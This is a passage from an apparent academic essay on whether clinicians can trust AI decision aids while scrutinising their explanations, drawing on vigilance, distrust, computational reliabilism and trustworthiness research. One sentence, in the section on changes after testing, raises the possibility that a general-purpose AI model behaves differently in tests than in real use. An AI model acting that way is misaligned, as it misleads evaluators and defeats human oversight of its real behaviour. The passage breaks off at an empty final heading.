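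Researchers could measure scrutiny by recording whether doctors open each explanation and how long they spend on it. Matschak and colleagues suggest tracking eye and mouse movements. But people can look at a text without thinking about it, so researchers should also plant mistakes in some explanations, such as a statement that asthma lowers the patient's risk. They should later ask the doctors what the explanations said. They would need to plant mistakes beside good recommendations as well as bad ones, because a doctor who rejects every recommendation with a strange explanation may be reading carefully but still making poor decisions.

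The researchers would also have to change how much doctors trust the program, not just compare doctors whose trust already differs. One group could spend several months using a version that made almost no mistakes, while another used a version that made occasional, visible ones. Both groups would then use the same version for the test, half of each group with explanations and half without. If Narayanan and Tan are right, the first group should examine the explanations less and notice fewer planted mistakes, and explanations should improve their decisions less. The researchers would have to check separately that all the doctors could find the mistakes when asked to look for them, and that they had enough time, because otherwise a lack of skill or time might be mistaken for trust.

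The clearest evidence against Narayanan and Tan would be a group of doctors who were slow to doubt the program's recommendations when they had no explanation, but who read every explanation carefully and caught the planted mistakes. These doctors would have settled habits of both trusting the program and checking its reasons. Someone who defines trust as reliance without monitoring could reply that the doctors do not really trust the program when they have explanations, because they are monitoring it. No experiment could refute that reply, because that definition rules out trusting a program while monitoring it.

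## Trust redefined to leave room for vigilance and distrust

A doctor could stop questioning the pneumonia program and still react if it did something strange. Several philosophers and psychologists build on this possibility by keeping trust as an attitude in its own right and adding vigilance or distrust to protect the user from errors. If this works, the doctor saves attention by trusting the program and still catches recommendations that would harm patients.

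### Trust with epistemic vigilance

In *Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware"), the philosopher Hauswald takes a position between two camps. "Trust enthusiasts" think people can and should trust AI once developers have made it trustworthy. "Trust sceptics" think we can trust only people, and merely rely on machines. Hauswald agrees with the sceptics that some forms of trust require feelings or a moral standing that current AI lacks, but thinks we can trust AI in C. Thi Nguyen's sense, by not questioning its outputs. Hauswald argues against the enthusiasts that any judgement that a system is trustworthy may be wrong, however well the system is designed, so users should combine trust with *epistemic vigilance*, a disposition to suspend the unquestioning attitude temporarily when they see signs of malfunction or unreliability.

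Vigilance in this sense is a disposition, which a person can have without exercising it. It does not include actively searching for signs of error, which Hauswald considers incompatible with trust. A vigilant doctor would stop if the program gave a low risk for a patient who was struggling to breathe. The doctor has this disposition all day, even if no such patient arrives, and can act on the program's estimates without thinking about their quality. A doctor who checks every explanation for mistakes is asking, for each patient, whether the program has done its job, which a trusting person is disposed not to ask.

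Under Hauswald's proposal, trust still saves attention, which appropriate reliance did not, and trust remains distinct from reliance, as Viehoff requires. It is less clear how much the proposal adds to Nguyen's account, which already allows strong reasons to overcome trust. A doctor who stops at a slightly odd blood pressure reading is safer than one who stops only when a patient collapses, but trusts the program less. Hauswald asks for a "sufficient degree" of vigilance, so a hospital deciding how sensitive its doctors should be to warning signs still has to choose between more trust and more protection.

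### Why it is hard to trust slightly less

Hauswald draws on the theory of epistemic vigilance that Dan Sperber and colleagues set out in 2010. According to *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026), they proposed that people check what others tell them for reasons to doubt it while still working out what it means. A listener may have doubts because the speaker seems incompetent or ill-intentioned, hesitates, or contradicts what the listener already knows. If nothing prompts doubt, the listener accepts the message. Some of these reactions seem innate, but people also learn many of them, such as suspicion of salespeople.

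Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, uses the theory to explain how people can trust one another without constantly falling for frauds. Implicit vigilance, which operates below awareness, leaves trust intact, while explicit vigilance destroys it. If you tell a friend that you trust her to look after your children and then install security cameras, she can fairly reply that you don't trust her. In Levy's view, people start checking explicitly only when their implicit vigilance has raised an alarm.

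Levy doubts that people can deliberately trust a little less, which is what a hospital worried about errors might ask of doctors who use the program. In 2020, academics on Twitter learned that another scientist had invented an anonymous anthropologist whose death from COVID-19 they had been mourning. Some then recalled warning signs, such as the stock photographs in posts about her own life and the donations she had collected through the other scientist's account. But a real person hiding her identity from her employer might have done the same. Levy argues that because such evidence is ambiguous, people who look for deception will find it, and each suspicious detail makes the next seem more telling. Trying to trust slightly less can therefore end in complete distrust. Training one's implicit vigilance instead would probably not help, because a reviewer who reads about retracted papers every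 day to sharpen their instincts will soon be searching for fraud in every manuscript.

Levy's argument is about trust between people and applies only partly to the pneumonia program. The doctor can consult the program's record, and if the program is right for 85 patients in 100, that figure does not depend on the doctor's mood. Individual explanations are more like the stock photographs, because a doctor determined to find something odd in a list of influential facts will often succeed, even when the recommendation is good. If Levy's argument also holds for AI, doctors who have been trying to be more sceptical can be expected to start rejecting a lot of good advice.

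### General doubts and particular outputs

Nguyen's account leaves room for doubt in another way, since Esi, the memory researcher, can question memory in general while accepting her particular memories. Similarly, Nguyen says, philosophers can debate whether anyone is justified in believing their senses and still trust their own, until they start to wonder whether the car in front of them is really a car. Nguyen does not discuss explainable AI, but this distinction would explain why studying a global explanation of the program seemed compatible with trusting it, while auditing each local explanation did not.

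The inference is harder to defend when general knowledge should make the user doubt a particular output. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau, 2026) gives the example of a medical professional who sees a mammogram of a dense breast that an AI has classified as cancerous. The professional knows that mammography works poorly on dense breasts, so they should doubt the classification. If they separated general and particular questions as strictly as Esi does at breakfast, they would accept it anyway, and the patient would not benefit from their knowledge. If their knowledge does affect how they see the image, they are questioning a particular output. Nguyen accepts that this can happen, since doubts about memory in general may lead to doubts about particular memories.

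A professional can still trust an AI in two ways after a global explanation shows that it fails on images of dense tissue. We usually trust something only within a certain domain, as we trust a doctor about medicine but not about jazz, so the professional might trust the AI only on images of less dense tissue. Or they might trust it on all images but treat dense tissue as sufficient reason to question a particular classification, as Nguyen would question a knowledgeable friend about the cast of one film. Both solutions work because dense tissue is easy to recognise. If the explanation had instead shown that the AI fails on scattered images with nothing obvious in common, the professional would not know which classifications to doubt. A global explanation therefore helps a trusting user only if it leaves them with a few recognisable exceptions, such as "asthmatics".

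An experiment by Vicente and Matute shows that knowing only that an AI makes mistakes can be of little help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), they asked 175 students to diagnose an imaginary disease from pictures of tissue by judging whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI gave wrong advice for 10 of the 60 samples, always those with 40% dark cells. Students who had been given no information about the AI's accuracy later estimated its error rate at 22% on average, which was closer to the true rate of about 17% than the other groups' estimates. Yet these students gave the AI's wrong answer for 29% of the samples on which it erred. They made their estimates only after the task, so they may not have known the error rate while they were deciding. Even if they had, they could not have worked out from the rate alone which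 samples to check.

### Trust and distrust as separate dimensions

Visser, Peters, Scharlau and Hammer go further than Hauswald, arguing in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that people can trust and distrust the same system at the same time. They follow Lewicki, McAllister and Bies, who in 1998 described trust and distrust in organisations as two related but separate dimensions. On this view, trust involves hope and confidence because one expects to benefit, while distrust involves scepticism and wariness because one expects harm. Low trust is therefore different from high distrust, and a doctor who has never heard of the program may neither trust nor distrust it. When trust and distrust are both high, people pursue opportunities while monitoring the risks.

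Visser and colleagues want this distinction because lowering trust is a crude way to prevent overreliance. A doctor who is less willing to rely on the program will follow less of its bad advice, but also less of its good advice. The doctor needs to be able to identify reasons *not* to rely on the program, an ability that Visser and colleagues associate with distrust.

Whether this removes the conflict described by Narayanan and Tan depends on how trust is defined. If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, a doctor can be willing to follow the program and also wary of it. On Nguyen's account, the doctor cannot both trust and distrust the program on the same task, because trust is unquestioning and distrust is actively questioning. The phrase "trust but verify" illustrates the disagreement, since Visser and colleagues list it among the ideas that fit the two-dimensional view, while Levy calls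 it an oxymoron. A doctor with high trust and high distrust also has to keep monitoring risks, which takes attention that unquestioning trust would save.

Trust and distrust coexist more easily when they concern different things. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) suggests trusting a system on the tasks its developers trained it for and distrusting it on others. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't require treating trust and distrust as separate dimensions, because we could equally say that the user trusts the system within a limited domain.

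The evidence for two dimensions is also incomplete. In *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation that includes several of these papers, Peters (2025) reports that analyses of trust questionnaires favour two dimensions over one, but considers the debate unresolved. Some researchers prefer a single scale with suspicion in the middle. In Peters's own experiments, people who reported more trust reported less distrust. The experiments measured each attitude with only one question, however, so participants may have treated one question as the reverse of the other. Many studies could not detect trust and distrust occurring together. *Between map and maze*, a review of work on trust in healthcare AI, reports that 17 of 82 papers mention distrust, and that at least one measured it on a scale from "distrust completely" to "trust completely", on which a doctor who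 felt both could not report both.

### Healthy distrust of a certified system

Paaßen and colleagues use *healthy distrust* for a justified, careful stance towards certain ways of using AI. They imagine a health insurer that uses a scoring system to estimate people's risk of future illness, then raises their premiums or refuses to cover them. Independent agencies have certified that the system meets various requirements. A customer may still be right to distrust it, even if its estimates are accurate, because the insurer would earn more from estimates that were too high. The customer might also object that they cannot see how the scoring works, or that a machine should never make such a decision.

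This is a good objection to the idea that people ought to trust any system that passes a checklist. It has less to do with the emergency doctor's problem, which is whether to act on one estimate for one patient. The customer mainly worries about the insurer's motives, and no explanation of the score would settle that worry. A list showing that age and blood pressure raised the estimate could be accurate without changing the insurer's incentive. We might also say that the customer distrusts the insurer and has no particular attitude to the software.

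Peters applies the term to people who use a system and need to doubt it enough to notice its errors. How much distrust is healthy depends on the risk, and Peters suggests that a creative task may call for almost no distrust and medical advice for a lot. This version does concern the doctor, and researchers can test whether encouraging it helps.

### Experiments on prompting distrust

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested whether telling people to be sceptical improves their decisions. Some participants sorted coloured shapes into two types using rules they had to work out from examples. Others judged whether pictures of faces and objects were real or AI-generated. The researchers ran each task once in a laboratory and once online, with 131 participants in all. Everyone first judged 216 images alone. At least a day later, they judged them again with advice that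 supposedly came from an AI and included no explanations. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, then returned to 90%.

Before the second session, all participants read that the AI was good at the task but made some errors. One group was told to use its advice. The other was told to remain cautious, to treat human intuition as a useful guide to possible errors, and to decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

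Peters and Scharlau measured performance with *d′* ("d-prime"), which shows how well someone can tell two categories apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

In the picture task, for example, H could be the share of fake pictures that a person calls fake, and F the share of real pictures that they call fake. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who guesses scores 0. Calling almost everything fake does not improve the score, because it raises both H and F. On average, d′ was 0.95 without advice and 1.83 with it. For a person who favours neither answer, that is a rise from about 68% correct to about 82%.

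| | Told to be sceptical | Told to use the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Overall change in d′ with advice | +0.85 | +0.89 |
| Change in d′ when the advice was right | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| Change in d′ when the advice was wrong | −0.64 | −0.68 |
| Final answer matched right advice | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Final answer matched wrong advice | 44.2% | 46.0% |

The instruction made almost no difference. Sceptical participants gained slightly less from good advice, and any reduction in the harm from bad advice was too small to establish. Only one of the four experiments, the laboratory version with shapes, showed the expected benefit, and the online version of the same task showed the reverse. The results also give little support to Levy's fear of a slide into distrust, since the sceptical group accepted nearly as much good advice as the others, although these participants had no long-standing trust in the AI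 to lose.

Participants did notice when the advice got worse, and they reported less trust and more distrust, though not after the first drop to 75%. When the advice improved again, these ratings did not recover, but participants' performance with the advice returned to its earlier level, a d′ of about 2.0. Their distrust seems to have been a general opinion of the AI that didn't help them pick out its errors.

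Peters suggests that a single instruction at the start may have mattered less than the participants' experience of the advice that followed. Participants had taken in the instruction, because those in the laboratory both heard and read it and those online had to summarise it in their own words. Peters recommends testing repeated warnings, including warnings just before errors. Researchers can give warnings just before errors they have planted, but a hospital doesn't know in advance where its program's errors are.

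In a second study, Peters and colleagues looked for vigilance that people might not be able to report. They showed students pairs of labelled shapes, asked which had appeared first, and used the answers to estimate how much attention each shape attracted. They expected wrongly labelled shapes to attract more, but found no such effect. When both labels were wrong, participants had less attention available overall, but this was unrelated to how well they judged the labels. In a quarter of the trials, participants could ask to see the shapes again before deciding, but few ever did. The method may be a poor test of vigilance, since participants could have treated the timing question and the labels as separate tasks.

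Warnings worked better in the experiment with tissue samples. Vicente and Matute told one group of students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and another that 80% were correct. When the AI erred, the first group gave the AI's wrong answer 13% of the time and the second 20%, compared with 29% for students who were given neither figure. The only clear difference was between the first group and the uninformed one, in the second half of the trials with advice. The warning did not make students reject good advice. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also helped. In a third, it gave some protection, but people with the AI's support still made more errors than people who worked alone.

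The results most likely differ because Vicente and Matute's students had practised the task and could do it well without help, so they could tell that the advice was wrong if they looked properly at a sample. Many of Peters and Scharlau's participants found their task hard, and the wrong advice could come with any image. The warnings also differed in wording, so the comparison is only suggestive. Neither study shows whether the warned participants checked every item or waited for something to look odd. Checking a pneumonia patient's risk takes much longer than checking which colour is in the majority.

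### Errors that give no sign

Vigilance can protect users only from errors that look or sound wrong, and fluent AI systems may make few of those. Maynard argues that language models have characteristics that mean something different in people. A person who speaks fluently about a complex subject usually knows it, because such fluency takes effort. A language model produces equally polished sentences whether they are true or false. It also helps without giving anything up, and users can see nothing it would gain from being believed. Maynard calls these characteristics "honest non-signals" because they are genuine but give users little information about whether an answer is reliable. People accept information by default when nothing prompts doubt, so they may never become vigilant.

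Maynard presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested directly, and expects it to apply less when people are making important decisions, know the subject well or get clear feedback about errors. An emergency doctor meets the first two conditions. Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users may be *more* vulnerable, because they are confident they would notice a mistake. People may learn to be suspicious of AI, as they did of advertising, but only if its errors have some recognisable feature.

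The pneumonia program doesn't converse with anyone, but its errors are just as hard to notice. It displays a low risk for an asthmatic in the same way as a low risk for anyone else, so the doctor's main clue is whether the estimate fits what they already know. This may save the asthmatic if the doctor remembers how dangerous pneumonia is for such patients, but it would not save patients whose danger showed only in a combination of test results that no doctor would recognise. A program that outperforms doctors would be most useful for those same patients. Peters makes a similar point about appropriate reliance, arguing that a user who could recognise every error would hardly need the AI's help.

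Working with an AI may also change the knowledge that vigilance depends on. In an earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it. If a doctor gradually adopts the program's assumptions about asthma, its estimates for asthmatics will no longer seem strange.

### Whether explanations could supply the missing signs

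An explanation might expose an error that would otherwise go unnoticed. The estimate "low risk" may look normal, but "asthma lowered the risk" should surprise a doctor who knows the disease, even one who is only reading the list to copy it into the patient's notes. If Sperber and colleagues are right that people monitor information while they are understanding it, the doctor could notice the problem without having set out to question the program. Trust is therefore compatible with reading a local explanation, though not with auditing it.

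This is the best case for combining trust with explanations, but it only works if the doctor reads them, and a doctor who trusts the program has little reason to do so. The explanation must also include something that conflicts with what the doctor knows. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations left participants with fewer questions even about wrong answers, though people were less likely to accept those answers when an explanation contradicted itself. A fluent explanation may therefore settle doubts that the answer alone would have left open.

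Maynard suggests that developers could make systems express uncertainty and state their limits. That would help only if a system expressed uncertainty more often when it was wrong than when it was right. If it expressed uncertainty about everything, doctors would soon ignore it.

A hospital could also program a warning that appears whenever asthma lowers an estimate. The doctor could then trust the program without reading most explanations, and stop when the warning appeared. This is very close to what Hauswald recommends. But someone would first have to discover the fault by studying the program, and the warning would cover only that fault. A doctor who got used to the warning might also take its absence as a sign that the estimate was sound, and be even less likely to notice an unforeseen error.

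## Basing trust on evidence of reliability instead of explanations

Under the proposals so far, the doctor has to notice when the pneumonia program makes a wrong recommendation. Some philosophers think good evidence that the program is usually right would help the doctor more than explanations. Most people trust a thermometer on this basis, without knowing how it works. If doctors may treat an opaque AI system the same way, they could trust the program without studying its explanations, and would no longer have to choose between trusting it and scrutinizing it during treatment.

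### Computational reliabilism

The most developed version of this idea is *computational reliabilism*, which *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) proposed for computer simulations. The paper starts from what Paul Humphreys called *epistemic opacity*. A process is opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that bear on whether its result is right. The person may have no access to the steps, perhaps because the computer generates and discards them too fast, or may be unable to *survey* them, which means checking them all in a finite time. Someone who understands the hardware could account for every step of a program that prints "hello world", but nobody could do this for a large simulation, so Humphreys calls such processes *essentially* opaque to human beings.

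If we could believe a result only after checking each step, we would have to reject most computational science. Durán and Formanek drop that requirement. They adapt Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from a bad machine was luck. In the computational version:

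If a person's belief in *p* results from *m*, and *m* is a reliable computer simulation, then the person's belief in *p* is justified.

Here *p* is a claim about the simulation's results, for example that they show a rise in Arctic temperatures. A process can make mistakes and still be reliable, as long as it is right most of the time.

Goldman's theory does not require anyone to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek find this too permissive, since it cannot explain why scientists work so hard to test their methods. On their account, a researcher can believe a result without surveying the computation, but a researcher who calls the process reliable must have reasons. They name four sources of such reasons:

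- *Verification and validation.* Verification establishes that the program solves its mathematical model correctly. Validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build different models of the same thing and see whether they agree. Ajelli and colleagues, for instance, compared two simulations of an epidemic, one that represented individual Italians and one that represented populations linked by travel. A result that appears in both is less likely to be an accident of how either one works.
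- *A history of successful and unsuccessful use.*
- *Expert knowledge.* This is a weak source on its own, because one expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended the view to medical AI. Durán and Pozzi's current version groups the evidence into three *reliability indicators*: the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific knowledge and practice that went into it, and the debates through which scientists and others come to accept its results. Their example of such debate is BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that picked out baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Favalli and colleagues warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team using the system then urged caution for those patients. Durán and Pozzi argue that such disputes strengthen the justification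 for believing an AI system's output, even though nobody has looked inside the algorithm.

A hospital that took this approach to the pneumonia program would ask how accurate it was for patients outside its training data, whether a different type of model gave similar estimates, how it had performed in other hospitals and whether lung specialists accepted its results. If the answers were good, the doctor could justifiably believe the program's estimate that a patient was at low risk without seeing which facts had influenced it.

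### Whether explanations need explaining

Defenders of computational reliabilism also doubt that explanations could justify trust in a model. To explain an opaque model, developers often build a second model that displays how the inputs affected the output. Durán and Jongsma ask why anyone should believe this second model describes the first correctly, since it may ignore important variables. The same question would apply to a third model that explained the second, so people eventually have to accept one of these models without an explanation. Durán and Pozzi add that even an accurate account of how a model reached its output does not show that the output is right. A program may classify a mole as melanoma because the mole is asymmetrical and more than six millimetres wide, but it may still be harmless.

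The point about the mole is sound, but the regress is a weaker argument than it looks. Computational reliabilism has its own regress, because the methods used to show that a system is reliable must themselves be reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. People can also test explanations by experiment, without needing a further explanation. The philosopher Uwe Peters lists several such tests in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024). Developers can hide the features that an explanation marks as important and see whether the model's performance drops, or compare several explanation methods and see whether they pick out the same features. A reliabilist has no reason to reject these tests, since they provide evidence that the explanation method is reliable.

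### Baron's dilemma

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, also concludes that trust can do without explanations, but argues from the definitions of trust. Many researchers say that explainability is necessary for trust in AI. Baron answers with a dilemma:

1. Some kinds of trust plausibly do require explainability, but they are not appropriate for AI.
2. The kinds of trust that are appropriate for AI do not require explainability.
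3. So explainability is not necessary for any kind of trust in AI that matters.

Baron distinguishes seven notions of trust and classifies each as *moderate* or *strong*. Baron discussed the main notions in *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), a radio interview on Australia's ABC.

| Notion of trust | What it adds to reliance | Requires explainability? | Appropriate for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unquestioning attitude (moderate) | The person does not keep asking whether the system is fit for the task | No | Yes |
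| Discretionary authority (moderate) | The person lets the system make certain decisions and expects it to work as it should | No | Yes |
| Goodwill (strong) | The person believes that the trusted party acts out of goodwill | Yes | No |
| Moral commitment (strong) | The person believes that the trusted party feels obliged to do the task | Yes | No |
| Responsiveness (strong) | The person believes that the trusted party takes their trust into account | Yes | No |

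Suppose I ask a friend to look after my cat. If I trust them in one of the strong senses, I expect them to do it out of goodwill or because they feel obliged. Baron thinks this expectation is reasonable only if I understand why they act as they do. I would need the same understanding of an AI system to trust it this way. But Baron thinks current systems have no minds, so they have no goodwill or sense of obligation for me to understand.

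Baron thinks a good record is enough for moderate trust. Testers can measure how often a diagnostic system is right, and whether it is equally accurate in America, Australia and Europe, without examining how it works internally. Baron imagines someone who finds an alien device that recommends recipes. If the recipes keep suiting the finder's tastes, the finder may reasonably rely on the device, even if its workings could not be explained even in principle. An explanation would make it easier to rely on the device, but Baron does not consider it a requirement.

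Some philosophers would dispute that strong trust is out of place. According to Durán and Pozzi, Starke and colleagues attribute a minimal kind of agency to AI. They compare AI to the Berlin key, which helps keep a house secure because people cannot remove it from the lock without locking the door. They also argue that an interpretable system gives people better reason to trust its "intentions". If so, people can place a kind of trust in AI that explanations support. However, a key cannot feel obliged to anyone, so this minimal agency does not meet the requirements of strong notions of trust.

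The meaning of "explainability" also shifts in Baron's argument. Understanding why a friend feeds my cat means knowing the friend's motives, but the list under a pneumonia estimate reveals no motives. This shift helps Baron's case, because even if an AI system had goodwill, the explanations that developers now provide would not show it.

The claim about moderate trust is more open to challenge. Baron says that people can decide to adopt an unquestioning attitude for practical reasons. C. Thi Nguyen's examples suggest that people have less control over this, since Nguyen could not stop being suspicious of other drivers after the crash. But the novice climbers support Baron's main point, because they learned to trust the rope by falling on it repeatedly, without an explanation of how it was made.

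Whether a good record *justifies* trust is harder to settle. Duede (2022) argues that past success alone cannot justify relying on deep learning models. Fan argues that opacity makes AI systems unfit to be trusted, while Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, replies that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. The alien device seems to me too easy an example, because whoever cooks the recipe finds out that evening whether it was good, and a bad one only spoils a dinner. The pneumonia program would have looked accurate on past records and still been dangerous for asthmatics. A record supports the next prediction only if the next case resembles the earlier ones in the ways that matter, and people sometimes cannot tell what matters until they know what the system responds to.

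Discretionary authority raises a different difficulty because the person expects the system to work *as it should*, which may include deciding on the right grounds. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from their facial features with about 95% accuracy. A judge who sentenced someone to prison for the curve of their nose would violate that person's rights, however accurate the network was. Everyone knew that this network used facial features, but the developers of a loan program may need an explanation to discover that it uses a stand-in for race. Baron's claim therefore holds for expectations about results, but expectations about grounds sometimes require that somebody can explain the system, though perhaps not its user.

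### Designing for trustworthiness

If users' trust is hard to control and may be misplaced, developers could focus on making their systems trustworthy. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) recommend this in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, after finding mixed evidence that explanations increase trust. They suggest that an explanation may not increase trust if the person already trusts the system completely or doesn't understand the explanation, or if the explanation reveals a fault.

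They define trustworthiness for a particular person and context. A system is trustworthy to someone in a context if and only if:

(a) the system works properly in that context, and

(b) the person would be justified in believing this if they came to believe it.

"Works properly" covers more than the written requirements. For example, a hiring system has to be fair even if nobody specified that. Because of condition (b), a new system for detecting cancer may be trustworthy to an engineer who understands it in detail but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about how it works. This differs from the usual idea that a system is either trustworthy or not, regardless of who is judging it.

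Kästner and colleagues give practical, moral and long-term reasons for putting trustworthiness before trust. Developers can do a lot to make a system work properly but have little influence over users' earlier experiences or their friends' opinions. A fair system in a courtroom will probably do less harm than a racist one, whether or not the judges trust it. People who trust a bad system are likely to lose that trust when it fails, while a good system can gain trust through use.

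Explanations can still help to satisfy condition (b), because someone who understands a system through accurate explanations may have better grounds for believing that it works. Kästner and colleagues point out that this is a claim about what people would be *justified* in believing, so experiments on what people actually believe cannot refute it. However, explanations are only one way to satisfy the condition. The oncologist could also read the results of a well-run trial. Explanations can also help developers with condition (a) by revealing faults to repair.

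### Scrutiny before use

On this approach, a hospital scrutinises an AI system before its doctors come to trust it. This sequence fits Ferrario and Loi's distinction between trying out a medical AI before clinical use and using it on patients. After enough good results, a physician may feel no need to monitor the system on the ward and can give that attention to the patient instead. Durán and Pozzi question why this should count as trust and not just reliance, since people often rely on things without checking them.

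Testing the program before trusting it avoids the conflict that Narayanan and Tan describe, because nobody has to question the program and trust it at the same time. Testing it on a thousand old cases takes effort once, whereas studying its explanations takes effort for every patient. But the doctor then makes decisions without using explanations, which is acceptable where deferring to the program leads to at least as many correct decisions as checking it.

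Durán and Jongsma take a slightly weaker position. They argue that reliability justifies a physician in believing a result but is not enough to justify acting on it, so physicians still have to deliberate. Some of this deliberation is compatible with trust. For example, a doctor can accept that a patient's risk is low and still ask whether anyone at home could call an ambulance. But Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, add that physicians should at least be able to "critically assess" whether the system's outputs are reasonable. A doctor who does this for every patient is questioning the program again, even without reading its explanations. A doctor who does it only when something looks odd is being vigilant in the way Hauswald recommends, and runs the same risk of missing errors that look normal.

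In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. Their criticism concerns the gap between justifying a belief and justifying acting on it.

### From the average to the individual patient

A doctor has to decide about one patient, and a system that is reliable across many cases can still be wrong about that patient. Durán and Pozzi raise this objection themselves. They imagine a system that usually agrees with human oncologists but classifies one patient with cancer as healthy. Under computational reliabilism, the system still counts as reliable, and Durán and Pozzi leave open whether physicians may keep relying on it.

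A single mistake is no reason to stop trusting a system, since one that is right 95 times in 100 will make about five mistakes. A mistake matters more if it is part of a pattern. Suppose the pneumonia program is right for 85 patients in 100, but for only 5 of the 10 with asthma and 80 of the 90 without. The doctor's belief that an asthmatic patient is at low risk comes from a process that is right 85% of the time if we count all patients, but 50% of the time if we count only those with asthma. Reliabilism does not determine which figure counts, and philosophers call this the *generality problem*.

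The natural reply is to test the program separately on each important group, but small groups provide little evidence. If a program makes no errors in a test of *n* patients, the highest error rate *p* that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, is given by:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an improved program makes no errors for 300 patients, 30 of whom have asthma, its overall error rate is probably below 1%, but its error rate for asthmatics could be almost 10%. To show that the rate for asthmatics is also probably below 1%, the hospital would need an error-free test on about 300 asthmatics, or 3,000 patients in all. For a combination of conditions that affects one patient in 100, it would need 30,000 patients. The hospital cannot run a test this large for every combination, so it has to choose which groups to examine, and explanations can help with that choice.

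Durán and Jongsma leave the list of reliability indicators open to other kinds of evidence. In their reply to critics, they accept Grote's suggestion that a measure of the system's uncertainty could be one indicator, in combination with others. Such a measure would give the doctor some information about the individual patient. But the pneumonia program's uncertainty could be low for asthmatics, because many of those in its data survived.

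The available indicators can also carry too much weight. Durán and Pozzi call this the "tyranny of the few" and say it is still unclear how many indicators would prevent it. A hospital that has only an accuracy figure will tend to judge the program by that figure, although evidence from other hospitals might have led it to a different judgment.

### Changes after testing

A test also shows only how accurate the program was at the time. After the hospital approves the program, a new strain of pneumonia may appear, the laboratory may change its equipment, or the developers may release an update. The program may also change the conditions under which it was accurate, for instance by leading the hospital to send home asthmatics, who had been surviving because they received intensive treatment.

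The obvious remedy is to repeat the tests, which a reliabilist can easily accept because a history of use is one of the sources of reliability. But trust can distort that history. Doctors who do not question the program may not report its errors, and if a patient deteriorates at home and goes to another hospital, the first hospital would count the case as a success. The first hospital therefore has to follow up a sample of patients, including those for whom nothing seemed to go wrong. Auditors or regulators could do this work, so the doctors could go on trusting the program without questioning it.

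Another problem is that a general-purpose AI model may behave differently in tests than in real use if it can tell them apart. Good test results would then be poor evidence of how it will behave with patients.

### Reasons and responsibility

Even perfect evidence of reliability would not give people everything they want from explanations. In the radio interview, Baron imagines a government sending someone a large debt notice from Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, for an amount that an AI system calculated. If officials can say only that the AI worked it out, the person has no way to challenge the decision. The system's accuracy in other cases would not help someone who believes their own debt is a mistake.

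Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, argues that the ability to explain *decisions* is what ultimately matters. Buijsman opposes uses of AI that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the outputs. But opaque systems can support even high-risk decisions if they are used in a way that lets people still explain what they decided. This position is compatible with computational reliabilism as a theory of when to believe a result, but it is a strong objection to using reliability as a reason to abolish explanations. It also counts against having a doctor simply defer to the program.

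Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, objects that nobody can properly take responsibility for an opaque system. Scientists divide their work and cannot check all of each other's evidence, so they must trust one another. In Koskinen's view, such trust is rational only if the trusted scientists can take responsibility for their results. An AI system cannot take responsibility, and its users cannot do so on its behalf without knowing how it works. For Koskinen, someone must be able to explain, on request, the criteria behind individual classifications.

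Uwe Peters replies that human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on a brain scan and cite their training and past accuracy, but cannot be certain that nothing else influenced the diagnosis. If opacity ruled out trust, no scientist could trust another. Peters also points out that developers choose the training data, test the model, and change and retrain it when they find a problem. Koskinen accepts that developers can be morally and sometimes legally responsible for opaque tools. Peters thinks they are also responsible for whether their methods meet the standards of good science, and worries that Koskinen's view would let them use opacity as an excuse.

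The comparison with human minds works against a demand for complete transparency, but it is less effective against Koskinen's request for criteria. When the neuroradiologist points to the plaques, a colleague can look at the same scan and disagree, whatever the neuroradiologist was really thinking. A record of past accuracy gives the colleague nothing comparable to dispute.

Peters seems to recognise this, and requires more than reliability. Developers must also work with scientific experts, monitor the model, and make sure that its explanations are understandable, plausible, consistent and "sufficiently faithful" to how the model works. The pneumonia program's developers would therefore have to know that asthma lowered its estimates and be ready to defend or correct this, even if the doctors using it never looked at an explanation.

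## Explanations redefined as help for the user's own judgement

Even if the developers of the pneumonia program could defend how it uses asthma, the emergency doctor would still have to decide what to do with each patient. Some researchers think a good explanation should help directly with that decision by helping the doctor think about the patient, and that it matters less whether the doctor learns how the program works. In one version of this idea, the program makes no recommendation, so the doctor has none to trust or question.

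### Evidence instead of a recommendation

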